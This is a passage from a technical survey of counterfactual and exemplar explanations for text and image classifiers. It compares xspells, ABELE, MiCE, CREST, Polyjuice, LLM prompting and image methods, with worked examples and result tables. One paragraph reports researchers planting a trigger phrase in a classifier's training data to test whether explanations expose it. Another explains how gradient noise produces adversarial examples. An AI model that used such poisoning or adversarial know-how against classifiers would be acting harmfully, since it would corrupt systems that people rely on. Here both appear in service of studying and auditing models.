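With λ = 1/(2d₀), the doubled cost of a candidate at distance d is d/d₀. A candidate twice as far from x as a₀ must therefore add more than two candidates to the coverage to be selected. The reasoning behind λ is flawed because the bound accounts for the original cost but not the doubled one. For m = 1, the gain of a₀ is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm stops at once and returns nothing. This problem does not occur at m = 5.

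The high dimension does make the penalty less useful. If the 200 neighbours lie between 29 and 31.3 from z, as in the calculation above, d/d₀ is at most about 1.08, so the penalty is nearly the same for every candidate and the choice depends almost entirely on coverage.

To illustrate the objective, Lampridis and colleagues scattered 100 artificial counter-exemplars over a plane and selected ten. The greedy algorithm spread its choices fairly evenly. When they instead used an objective that rewards large average distances between the selected points, the selected points lay near the decision boundary, and some were close together. However, the plane has only two dimensions, and distance is more informative there than in high-dimensional spaces.

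### An illustration with eight points

The following example is invented. A review x has the latent vector z = (0, 0), and b labels it negative. Eight neighbours, A to H, have these labels and distances:

| Neighbour | Latent vector | Label from b | Distance from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.9, 0.4) | negative | 0.98 |
| B | (0.5, 0.2) | negative | 0.54 |
| C | (0.1, −0.6) | negative | 0.61 |
| D | (1.5, −0.1) | positive | 1.50 |
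| E | (1.6, −0.7) | positive | 1.75 |
| F | (1.8, −0.4) | positive | 1.84 |
| G | (−0.6, 2.0) | positive | 2.09 |
| H | (−0.5, 2.4) | positive | 2.45 |

A decision tree first splits off D, E and F, whose first coordinates are greater than 1.0. It then splits the rest at a second coordinate of 1.2, which separates G and H from the three negative reviews. The rule for x is therefore "first coordinate ≤ 1.0 and second coordinate ≤ 1.2 → negative".

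A, B and C satisfy the rule. If xspells showed two examples of each kind, the exemplars would be B and C. Choosing by distance alone would make D and E the counter-exemplars, but they come from the same group, so a reader would not learn about the other way to get a positive label.

For the diverse choice, let m = 2 and use the distances in the table without rescaling. The neighbour sets are {D, F} for D, {E, F} for both E and F, and {G, H} for both G and H. The nearest candidate is D, so d₀ = 1.50 and λ = 0.33. The gain of each candidate is the number of newly covered points minus d/1.50:

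| Candidate | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | already chosen |
| E | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| F | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| G | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| H | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The algorithm picks D and then G, one from each group. The set {D, G} has g = 2.81, compared with 1.92 for {D, E}, and no other pair has a higher g. The theorem guarantees only 0.81. If the limit were three examples, the algorithm would still stop after two, because no other candidate has a positive gain.

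ABELE would first compare the two positive leaves. The vector z violates one condition of each, so ABELE keeps both counterfactual rules. It might then draw the vector (1.2, 1.5), which the tree labels positive because its first coordinate is greater than 1.0. But the nearest neighbour that b has labelled is B, which is 1.48 away and negative. Only another query to b would show whether the decoded text is a counter-exemplar.

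### ABELE's saliency map and morphing images

ABELE condenses its exemplars into a map. For each pixel i, the map contains

s[i] = median of (x[i] − e[i]) over all exemplars e.

Guidotti and colleagues colour pixels yellow where the image x and the exemplars agree, blue where only x has ink, and red where only the exemplars do. They read the yellow areas as parts that must stay the same for the classifier b to give the same label, and the red and blue areas as parts that may change. By this reading, a nine may have a more compact circle, a zero may lean more, and a boot may have a higher neck, but the leg of the nine and the space between two trouser legs must stay.

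The claim about red and blue has some support, because the exemplars do change those areas and keep the label. The claim about yellow does not follow, because a pixel is also yellow if the decoder never changed it. The black corners of a digit are yellow for that reason, and nobody tested what b does when they turn white.

The median also hides changes. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in x, and 190, 60, 205, 40 and 198 in five exemplars. The differences are 10, 140, −5, 160 and 2, and their median is 10. The pixel looks fixed, even though it is much darker in two of the five exemplars, which still have the same label as x.

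The formula also compares decoded images with x itself, not with its reconstruction, so any blur that the autoencoder adds to all its output will appear on the map as if it were a permissible change. Guidotti and colleagues describe the map as highlighting areas that push the image into another class, but the formula does not use counter-exemplars.

A second visualisation does use them. ABELE takes the vector z of the image and the vector c of a counter-exemplar, and decodes points on the straight line between them:

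z + t · (c − z), for values of t between 0 and 1.

The result is a series of pictures in which, for example, a nine gradually turns into a four. Querying b on these pictures narrows down where the label changes. If it changes between t = 0.6 and t = 0.7, the pictures at those two points differ much less than the original nine and four do, so they make a more precise contrast. However, a different route through the latent space might cross the boundary elsewhere and suggest a different reason for the change.

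### Where the procedure breaks down

LORE's rule for the loan applicant is useful because it refers to named columns. A condition on an unnamed latent coordinate, such as "first coordinate ≤ 1.0", means nothing to a reader, so ABELE and xspells compute a rule but don't show it. Lampridis and colleagues would like to translate such rules into rules about texts, which they call a challenging task. Guidotti and colleagues concede that ABELE does not enable logical reasoning. Readers see only a handful of samples from each side of the rule, whereas LORE gives them conditions they can test one at a time.

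The procedure also needs both labels in the neighbourhood. If b gives all 200 neighbours the same label, the tree has a single leaf and xspells can't produce counter-exemplars. This is most likely when b's label is stable over a large region. If one in a hundred nearby texts would get the other label, a random neighbourhood of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them. SMOTE can't help in that case because it has no texts with the missing label to interpolate between. With two such texts, it could only place new vectors on the line between them. A genetic search works better because it targets the missing label, but it can also fail.

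Repeating the procedure on the same text can produce different sentences, because the neighbours are random and a slightly different neighbourhood can lead to a different tree. The xspells encoder adds more variation because it also draws z at random. Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge these sources of randomness. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the sentences are still one arbitrary selection out of many. To check whether a pattern in the exemplars means anything, users should run the method several times and see if the pattern persists.

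Classifier errors make the examples harder to interpret. In the run with Optimus and a neural network, the network misclassified the negative film review "You can practically hear george orwell turning over" as positive. One exemplar is "a charmer from belgium", and one counter-exemplar complains about a formulaic film with a lame title. (The 2022 paper's discussion of this case names the wrong autoencoder at one point, but the printed sentences match only the Optimus run.) A reader of the review would expect the exemplars to be negative and the counter-exemplars positive. xspells is still working correctly, because exemplars must share the label b assigns, which is wrong in this case. A developer who sees a hostile review grouped with praise may notice the error, but the exemplars don't show which words caused it.

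In the same experiment, a random forest also misclassified the review, but the exemplars and counter-exemplars for its decision barely contrast. Frequent words in the exemplars include "bad" and "offensive", which is odd for texts that the forest labels positive. Lampridis and colleagues suggest that the forest may have overfitted in this region, so that its labels follow no clear pattern. Poor decoding is at least as likely an explanation, because one counter-exemplar is little more than a list of actors' names, and a reader could not say whether it is positive or negative.

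Multiple topics make the problem worse. In one collection of questions, the classifier has to recognise those that ask about an entity. Both classifiers misjudged "What is money made of" in the runs with Optimus, where its exemplars include questions about the third largest city in America and the steps in a New York landmark. These exemplars suggest that b mistook the question for another type, but they don't show why.

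### Finding the closest counterfactual

Both methods choose from the vectors they generate rather than searching for the smallest change to x that would alter b's label, so a closer counterfactual may exist. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collect proofs that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard for many classifiers. With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in a text, these include ReLU neural networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers, and sums of decision trees, which are closely related to random forests.

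Artelt and colleagues study how hard it is to approximate the best counterfactual, defined as the one that minimises the squared error between the model's output and the desired output plus a weighted cost for the change to the input x. They prove that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm that is fast on every input can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. The theorems cover only the worst case and discrete inputs, so the question remains open for continuous features. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be more reasonable to look for some counterfactual with useful properties than for the closest one.

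Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a single decision tree, because a program can check every leaf. This is a good reason for LORE and ABELE to replace b with a tree before they look for counterfactual rules. But the answer is exact only for the tree, and it holds for b only where the tree copies b correctly.

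## Rewriting a text until the label changes

The counter-exemplars of xspells can differ from the explained text in almost every word. Another family of methods edits the explained text instead. If changing only a few words changes the label, at least one of those words must matter to the classifier b.

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) prints rewrites of one negative film review by people and by several methods, and they show how differently the methods work. The reviewer complains that the film uses quantum mechanics to justify "nonsensical ideas" and tries to "denigrate established truths". Each rewrite is meant to make the classifier b output "positive". Here b is a BERT model, a neural network that learned general patterns of language from a large collection of text before being trained to label film reviews.

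### Measuring an edit

Let x_i be one of N texts and x′_i its edited version. The flip rate is the share of edits that change b's label:

FR = (1/N) · Σ 1[b(x′_i) ≠ b(x_i)],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When there are more than two labels, some papers count only changes to a chosen target label. The flip rate treats a near miss as a complete failure, so Nguyen and colleagues also report the probability change, which is the average rise in the probability that b assigns to the target label.

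The edit distance d(x, x′), also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into x′. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Counted in words, the edit "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" has a distance of 7, with four substitutions and three deletions. A second edit, which ends in "managed to engage the audience", has a distance of 3. Dividing by the 11 words of the original gives 0.64 and 0.27. Some papers divide by the length of the original and others by the length of the longer text, while CEval reports the plain count.

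Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, usually GPT-2. The model assigns each word z_i a probability p given the words before it, and for a text of n words

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(z_i | z_1, …, z_{i−1})).

If every word had a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of natural writing, although bland sentences also have low perplexity.

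Diversity compares two edits of the same text, x′_i and x″_i:

Div = (1/N) · Σ d(x′_i, x″_i).

The diversity of a text's edits tends to rise with edit distance, because two edits that each change only a few words can't differ much from each other. In CEval's results, the correlation between the two measures is 0.93.

### MiCE

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, hide the words that most influence b's prediction and fill the gaps with T5, a language model already trained to restore missing stretches of text.

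MiCE first trains the editor for the task. It uses gradients to find the words with the most influence on b's score for a label, hides them, and trains T5 to restore them from the remaining text with the label written in front. T5 thus learns which wordings go with "positive" and which with "negative". To explain a negative review, MiCE then does the following:

1. Hide a certain percentage of the words, starting with those that have the largest gradients.
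2. Write "positive" in front of the text and let T5 fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Query b on all 15 results.
4. Repeat this with other percentages between 0 and 55, using a binary search with four levels to find a small percentage that still changes the label.
5. If no version flips the label, keep the three with the highest probability of "positive" and edit those again, for at most three rounds in total.

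A round that starts from three versions takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 queries. Ross and colleagues report an average of 15 seconds per film review.

MiCE's version of the quantum review calls the work an "excellent film" that "has nothing more to say than to condemn quantum mechanics", and b labels it positive even though the words "nonsensical" and "denigrate" remain. The edit makes about a dozen other changes, but "excellent" may have been enough on its own. Ross and colleagues concede that their edits are not strictly minimal, meaning that part of an edit could be enough to change the label. Users could check this by undoing the changes one at a time and querying b after each.

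On 5,000 reviews from IMDB, a film website, MiCE changed the label every time and edited 17.3 per cent of the words on average. Without the training stage, it changed 99.5 per cent of the labels but edited 36.0 per cent of the words. The search alone is therefore enough to change nearly every label, and the training mainly makes the edits smaller.

Ross and colleagues call MiCE model-agnostic but also say it requires a differentiable classifier. It needs b's gradients and probabilities, so it can't explain the random forests that xspells was tested on. It also needs a collection of similar texts to train the editor, though labels predicted by b work about as well as the true ones.

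The edits can show what b relies on. In one favourable review, MiCE changed the closing score from "7/10" to "4/10", and the label became negative although the rest of the text was still full of praise. Few people asked to make a review negative would change only the score. Ross and colleagues also examined the 902 edits that changed at most 5 per cent of the words. When the target was "negative", MiCE removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict.

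They also planted a fault in a classifier for a multiple-choice reading test. In a tenth of the training texts, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence with the correct answer. The resulting classifier was as accurate as the original, at 84 per cent, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. But 17.2 per cent of MiCE's edits contained the planted phrase. LIME could not have found the phrase in texts that lack it.

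This is closer to a test against a known answer than a flip rate is, but it's hard to say whether 17.2 per cent is a good result. Nobody knows in how many texts the classifier relied on the phrase, and Ross and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for edits that explain the original classifier. If they trained the editor on the altered texts, it may have inserted the phrase simply because the phrase was common in them.

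### Polyjuice

Polyjuice (Wu et al., 2021) generates edits without using b. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on existing pairs of original and edited sentences. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) says that each pair has a control code naming the type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle.

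Polyjuice users choose a code and can also mark where to edit by blanking out words. For the quantum review, someone might blank out "nonsensical", choose "lexical", and get back "fascinating" or "outdated". Polyjuice can return either word because it doesn't aim for a particular label. The output also needs cleaning. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some texts still contained the placeholder words.

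The user runs the classifier b on the edits only after they have been generated, and keeps those that change its output the most. This requires only labels, or probabilities for a finer ranking. Because the edits don't depend on b, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) doubts whether Polyjuice explains b at all. This seems too strict, since a flipped label is a fact about b no matter who wrote the text, and the random neighbours in xspells don't depend on b either. However, filtering can only reveal b's reliance on features that the edits change. If no edit changes the score at the end of a review, filtering can't show that b relies on it.

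*TIGTEC* (2023) raises the more practical objection that Polyjuice needs edited pairs for training, which most classification tasks lack. Polyjuice also has trouble with long texts. In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) ran it on IMDB reviews averaging 184 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its versions averaged only 95.

### CREST

CREST keeps MiCE's T5 editor but finds the words to hide in another way. It trains a rationaliser, a classifier in two parts. The first part reads the text x and produces a mask z with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. The second part assigns the label from the kept words alone:

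ŷ = pred(x ⊙ z),

where ⊙ multiplies each word's representation by its 0 or 1. A budget B limits the mask to a share of the text, so with B = 0.3 the rationaliser may keep 60 words of a 200-word review. CREST hides those words, writes the opposite label in front, and lets T5 fill the gaps. This avoids MiCE's expensive search.

CREST also needs no access to b while it writes, which limits how well its edits explain b. It masks the words that its rationaliser uses, and the rationaliser is a different classifier from b. If b relies on "7/10" and the rationaliser relies on adjectives, CREST will edit the adjectives. Its version of the quantum review opens with "A quantum-sensical thriller", and b still labels it negative.

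Treviso and colleagues report much better results for CREST than for MiCE:

| IMDB edits | Judged to have the target label | Share of text changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST, B = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.66 | 50.7 |
| CREST, B = 0.3 | 75.8% | 0.33 | 67.3 |
| MiCE with binary search | 72.1% | 0.20 | 76.7 |
| Polyjuice | 36.7% | 0.45 | 68.6 |
| Edits by people | 93.4% | 0.14 | 72.9 |

MiCE's 72.1 per cent and the 100 per cent that Ross and colleagues measured come from different tests. Treviso and colleagues gave MiCE a different classifier and disabled its check for successful edits. More importantly, they judged every edit with a separate classifier that none of the methods was explaining. An edit can explain b perfectly and still fail this test. If b depends on the score in a review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" shows that dependence, but a better classifier will still label the review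 positive. The test measures whether the sentiment of the text has changed, which concerns the first kind of ground truth, the reasons for the label in the world.

The perplexities are also suspicious. CREST's edits at B = 0.5 have a perplexity of 50.7, lower than the original reviews' 66.5. But four annotators who rated a hundred edited texts found those written by people more natural than CREST's.

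### Prompting a large language model

The simplest method is to tell a large language model how b labelled the text and ask for a small edit that would change the label. This requires querying b twice, once to write the request and once to check the result. Nguyen and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2 and one worked example. In the quantum review, LLaMA-2 replaced "nonsensical" with "inspiring" and "denigrate" with "celebrate" and changed nothing else. The result reads well, but b still labels it negative. LLaMA-2 changed words that would matter to a person because it had no information about which words affect b's label.

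The methods therefore differ a good deal in the access they need:

| Method | How it decides what to change | What it needs from b |
|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Largest gradients, then a search | Gradients and probabilities |
| Polyjuice | The user or GPT-2 | Nothing to write; labels or probabilities to filter |
| CREST | Mask from a separate rationaliser | Nothing to write; labels to check |
| Prompting | The language model's judgement | Labels |

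### CEval

Nguyen and colleagues built CEval because the papers that introduced such methods had tested them in incompatible ways. They illustrate this with four methods:

| Method | Datasets | Measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | IMDB, RACE, Newsgroups | Flip rate, fluency, minimality | Variants of MiCE |
| CF-GAN | Hate speech, SST-2, SNLI | Fidelity, perceptibility, naturalness | SEDC, PWWS+, Polyjuice, TextFooler |
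| CORE | IMDB, MNLI | Diversity, closeness, accuracy | Polyjuice, GPT-3, human edits |
| DISCO | SNLI, WANLI | Flip score, diversity, accuracy | Tailor, Z-aug, human edits |

No two of these papers use both the same dataset and a measure with the same name, so a reader can't tell from them which method is better.

CEval uses two datasets for which people have written edits. The first consists of 488 IMDB reviews, 243 negative and 245 positive. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers rewrite them to reverse the sentiment, and Gardner and colleagues later obtained a second set of edits from experts. The second dataset, SNLI, contains pairs of short sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It has only crowd edits. The classifiers are BERT models with an accuracy of 89 per cent on IMDB and 90 per cent on SNLI.

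Nguyen and colleagues considered twelve published methods and kept those that had working code and could be applied to any classification task. They excluded Polyjuice because its control codes prevent it from meeting the second condition. This left MiCE, CREST and GBDA, and they added LLaMA-2. GBDA comes from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a classifier. It uses gradients to adjust a probability distribution over words, with extra terms that favour fluent text close in meaning to the original.

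GPT-3.5 rated grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the average. The edit distance covers only edits that changed the label.

| Data and method | Flip rate | Probability change | Perplexity | Edit distance | Diversity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LLaMA-2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 41.3 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 3.14 |
| IMDB, MiCE | 1.00 | 0.91 | 62.1 | 38.5 | 48.4 | 2.77 |
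| IMDB, GBDA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 84.1 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 2.30 |
| IMDB, CREST | 0.71 | 0.70 | 44.7 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 2.27 |
| IMDB, experts | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56.2 | 29.3 | 38.7 | 2.96 |
| IMDB, crowd | 0.85 | 0.84 | 52.4 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 2.93 |
| SNLI, LLaMA-2 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 57.0 | 6.15 | – | 3.63 |
| SNLI, MiCE | 0.85 | 0.65 | 160 | 5.64 | – | 3.33 |
| SNLI, GBDA | 0.94 | 0.86 | 143 | 4.85 | – | 2.16 |
| SNLI, CREST | 0.39 | 0.10 | 60.9 | 3.53 | – | 2.72 |
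| SNLI, crowd | 0.75 | 0.64 | 72.1 | 4.06 | – | 3.58 |

No method is best at both changing the label and producing good text. LLaMA-2 writes the best text on both datasets but leaves three in ten labels unchanged on IMDB and six in ten on SNLI. MiCE and GBDA change most labels but produce worse text. For instance, GBDA replaces "quantum mechanics" with "experimental depression" in the quantum review, and b labels the result positive.

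MiCE flips the label of every IMDB review but changes the predicted probability less than GBDA does. The smaller change is a good sign for an explanation, because MiCE stops at the first edit that flips the label and so often ends close to the classifier's decision boundary. Edits by the other methods mostly end with a probability near 0 or 1.

The flip rates are not directly comparable, because MiCE and GBDA can test their edits on b and continue until one works, whereas LLaMA-2 gets a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 70 per cent chance of flipping the label, three attempts would flip 97 per cent of the labels, and checking them would take only label queries. The real gain would probably be smaller, since attempts on the same review are unlikely to be independent, and CEval doesn't test the effect of repeated attempts.

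In CEval's tests, LLaMA-2 apparently either rewrote much of a review or changed too little to flip the label. Its successful edits changed 73.9 words on average, but all its edits together averaged only 59.2. With a flip rate of 0.70, the failed edits must have averaged about 25 words. This estimate is rough. The same calculation for GBDA gives an impossible result, so the two sets of averages may not be fully consistent.

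The text quality scores may also be unreliable. Two language models that rated the same texts, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, both gave higher scores to LLaMA-2's edits than to those by people. Nguyen and colleagues suggest investigating whether language models are biased as judges. The scores could reflect a bias toward text written by similar models, but they could also reflect careless writing by the crowd workers.

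### What human edits can serve as a reference for

People's edits changed b's label in only 81 to 85 per cent of the IMDB reviews. Nguyen and colleagues treat these edits as the gold standard and conclude that the classifier has limitations. It does, but an explanation is supposed to reveal them. The people who wrote the edits never saw b and were asked to change how a reader would judge the film, a task that does not show what b responds to.

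In the quantum review, a crowd worker changed "nonsensical" to "wise" and added a closing sentence that recommends the film "for everyone". This rewrite does what the task asked for, but b still labels the text negative, so it is wrong as an explanation of b. MiCE's garbled version is the better explanation because it contains a change that affects b.

Even a human edit that flips the label isn't a reliable standard for judging other explanations. Ross and colleagues ran MiCE on 76 reviews where an expert's edit had changed their classifier's label. The two sets of edits were similar in size, at 14.9 and 17.9 per cent of the words, but MiCE changed only 29.8 per cent of the words that the experts had changed. MiCE would therefore score poorly against the human edits. Yet for the review that depends on "7/10", the correct edit may change none of the words that an expert would.

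People also edit the same text differently. The expert and crowd versions of a review differ from each other by 38.9 words on average, more than either differs from the original. *AutoCAD* (2022) adds that human rewriting is slow and expensive, and that annotators who keep making the same kinds of changes can introduce new spurious patterns. Human edits are still a sensible standard for how small and fluent a successful rewrite can be.

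### Gradients against prompts, and ratings by experts

McAleese and Keane reached a similar result with other methods. They explained BERT classifiers on 1,000 items each from SST-2 (short film reviews) and QNLI (pairs labelled by whether a sentence answers a question). HotFlip uses gradients to pick the words that will change the classifier's output most. CLOSS also uses gradients but considers only words that a language model finds plausible in that place. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo, either directly ("naive") or after first asking it which words were important ("guided"). Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance.

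| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| FIZLE-naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

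Prompting works almost as well as CLOSS on film reviews but much less well on QNLI. In a review, the words that convey the sentiment to a reader usually also determine b's label, so a language model can predict which words to change. On QNLI, CLOSS flips nearly every label while leaving 95 per cent of the text unchanged. Such a small change rarely affects whether a sentence answers a question, so many of these flips probably exploit errors in b. They still show how b behaves, and a method that edits text to change its meaning would miss them.

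These measures also fail to predict readers' judgements. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares Polyjuice with two other generators on sentences from the US central bank's speeches, minutes and press conferences. The classifier labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. PPLM steers GPT-2 by altering its internal representations, so it loosely resembles xspells. RELITC hides the words that most affect b's prediction and refills them one by one. Paid native speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, and central bank staff rated the fluency and plausibility of edits to five of those sentences.

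| Generator | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Fluency, lay readers | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 0.31 | 91.0 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 0.51 | 0.69 | 37.0 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| RELITC | 0.74 | 0.14 | 100.9 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity and the worst ratings. It often stopped in the middle of a sentence, which perplexity hardly penalises. Across individual edits, the lay readers' fluency ratings correlated at −0.06 with perplexity and −0.21 with edit distance, so readers slightly preferred smaller edits. RELITC's edits were the most fluent, but experts found them less plausible than Polyjuice's because RELITC misused technical terms. That ranking is based on only five sentences and could easily change. The low plausibility of all three is more convincing, since the experts named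 specific errors, such as claims that contradict the rest of the sentence.

### Language models that explain their own labels

A large language model can also be the classifier. A user can ask it to label a text and then to edit the text so that the label would change. The edited text is a self-generated counterfactual, and the user can check whether the label changes by submitting it in a new conversation.

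A model's edits need to be tested in a new conversation, because a model that still sees the earlier exchange can read off the expected answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had models predict from a description whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then edit the description to change the prediction. Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended label to 67 per cent of its own edits in a new conversation, but to 99 per cent when the earlier exchange was still in view. Arithmetic was much harder, and most models succeeded on fewer than one in ten problems. One model, asked to change a word problem so that its answer would be 25, changed a quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the edited problem was 22, but the model answered 26.

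Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such edits are also as small as possible. For ordinary reviews nobody can know this, because there are too many possible texts to try. They therefore used descriptions with only two to four features, such as age and education, and queried each model on every combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. This reveals the true closest counterfactual z* for each record z. The excess distance of an edit z′ is

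ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*),

where d is scaled so that the two most different records are 1 apart.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the seven models changed the label in an average of 97.1 per cent of income cases, but they often changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always changed the label, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46 per cent of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest available value for every feature. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models changed the label in only 36.3 per cent of income cases, because their edits usually stopped short of the boundary. Across all models and tasks, the edits exactly matched a closest counterfactual in an average of 2.9 per cent of cases with the first request and 14.9 per cent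 with the second.

Unstable labels don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 per cent of its failed edits still failed under every wording. Their test is one of the few in the field with a known correct answer, but it covers only the closest counterfactual and only inputs simple enough to list.

Kalyvas and colleagues returned to film reviews in 2026 with ten open models of between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Even when asked for minimal edits, the largest models did well. Qwen2.5 72B changed its own label in 94.0 per cent of the reviews, compared with 3.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between success and a model's ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Most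 of the gain among the Llama models comes below that size, with 79.9 per cent at 8 billion parameters and 82.4 per cent at 70 billion. Labels are also easier to change for reviews than for incomes, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an obvious edit, whereas the age at which a model's prediction changes is hard to guess. Nobody knows how much smaller the successful edits to reviews could have been.

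Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the important words before editing them. In their table, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 cases compared with the plain request and fell in 9, including all six with the three largest Qwen models, although they write that this step lowers the rate. The edits overlapped more with passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. Kalyvas and colleagues point out that such edits can look more convincing without being more faithful to the model.

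### Edits that leave the label alone

All these methods return counter-exemplars, but hardly any return exemplars. Without exemplars, a reader learns one way to change the label but not which changes leave it the same. ABELE's exemplars for a handwritten nine show that the digit's circle can become more compact without changing the label.

Every failed edit can serve as an exemplar, because it is a similar text with the same label. MiCE can generate up to 420 candidates for one review, and Polyjuice's filter discards every edit that leaves the label unchanged. CEval counts the crowd worker's version of the quantum review as a failure, but that version is the most informative exemplar in the set, because it shows that b labels a review negative even when the last sentence recommends the film to everyone.

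## Changing an image until the label changes

Unlike a text, an image can change without anyone noticing. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and moving each of them up or down by one step on its 0–255 brightness scale leaves the picture looking the same. But the right combination of these small changes can change the label that a classifier b gives the image. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example.

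A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose b multiplies each of the 196,608 numbers by a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If every number moves one step in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 19.7. Steps in random directions mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by only 0.04. This is why noise calculated from b's gradients can easily flip a label that random noise rarely flips. Neural networks are more complicated, but close to any one image, many of them behave roughly like such a sum.

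An adversarial example fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation, since it is a barely changed version of the input x with a different label. It is also faithful to the classifier b, which does respond to the added noise. But as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, people cannot inspect an invisible change for spurious correlations. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) therefore requires the change to be semantically meaningful as well as small.

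Most methods try to meet this requirement by searching only among images that a generative model G can produce, as ABELE does with its autoencoder. In the basic version, they look for a latent vector z that minimises

loss(b(G(z)), target label) + λ · d(G(z), x).

The loss is large when b gives the target label a low probability. The function d measures the distance from x, and λ sets how much that distance counts. A generator that has learned to draw faces mostly produces faces, not noise patterns, so the search has to change something like the mouth or the hair.

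### PIECE and StylEx

Two early methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns random vectors into images. The generator trains against a discriminator, as ABELE's encoder does, but here the discriminator evaluates the images themselves, which makes them more realistic.

Kenny and Keane introduced PIECE in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020). To explain a neural network, PIECE needs access to the features that the network computes from an image. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), it identifies exceptional features, whose values in the image would be improbable in the target class. It changes them to probable values, starting with the most exceptional, and a GAN turns the result into an image. For example, to change a nine into a four, PIECE might start with a feature that responds to the closed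 top of the loop.

PIECE can also return the last image before the label changes, called a semi-factual. This image has the same label as x, so it is an exemplar, and it shows how much of the change can be made before b assigns a different label.

StylEx comes from *Explaining in Style* (2021), by a team at Google. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN in which single latent numbers often control single visible attributes. An ordinary GAN trains without b and, like ABELE's decoder, may leave out what b relies on, such as the small signs of a disease in a picture of a retina. StylEx therefore trains the GAN together with an encoder and adds the penalty

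KL(b(x′) ‖ b(x)),

where x′ is the reconstruction of x and b(·) stands for b's probabilities. The penalty grows when b's output for the reconstruction differs from its output for the original. ABELE's autoencoder has no such safeguard. In return, StylEx needs b's gradients and a new GAN for every classifier.

After training, StylEx changes one latent number at a time on many images and records the average effect on b's score for the target class. It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which this change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. The resulting explanations have the form "with larger pupils, the probability of 'cat' would be 10 per cent lower". If a single edit changed the eyes, ears and mouth together, a reader could not tell which mattered.

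### Steering a diffusion model with gradients

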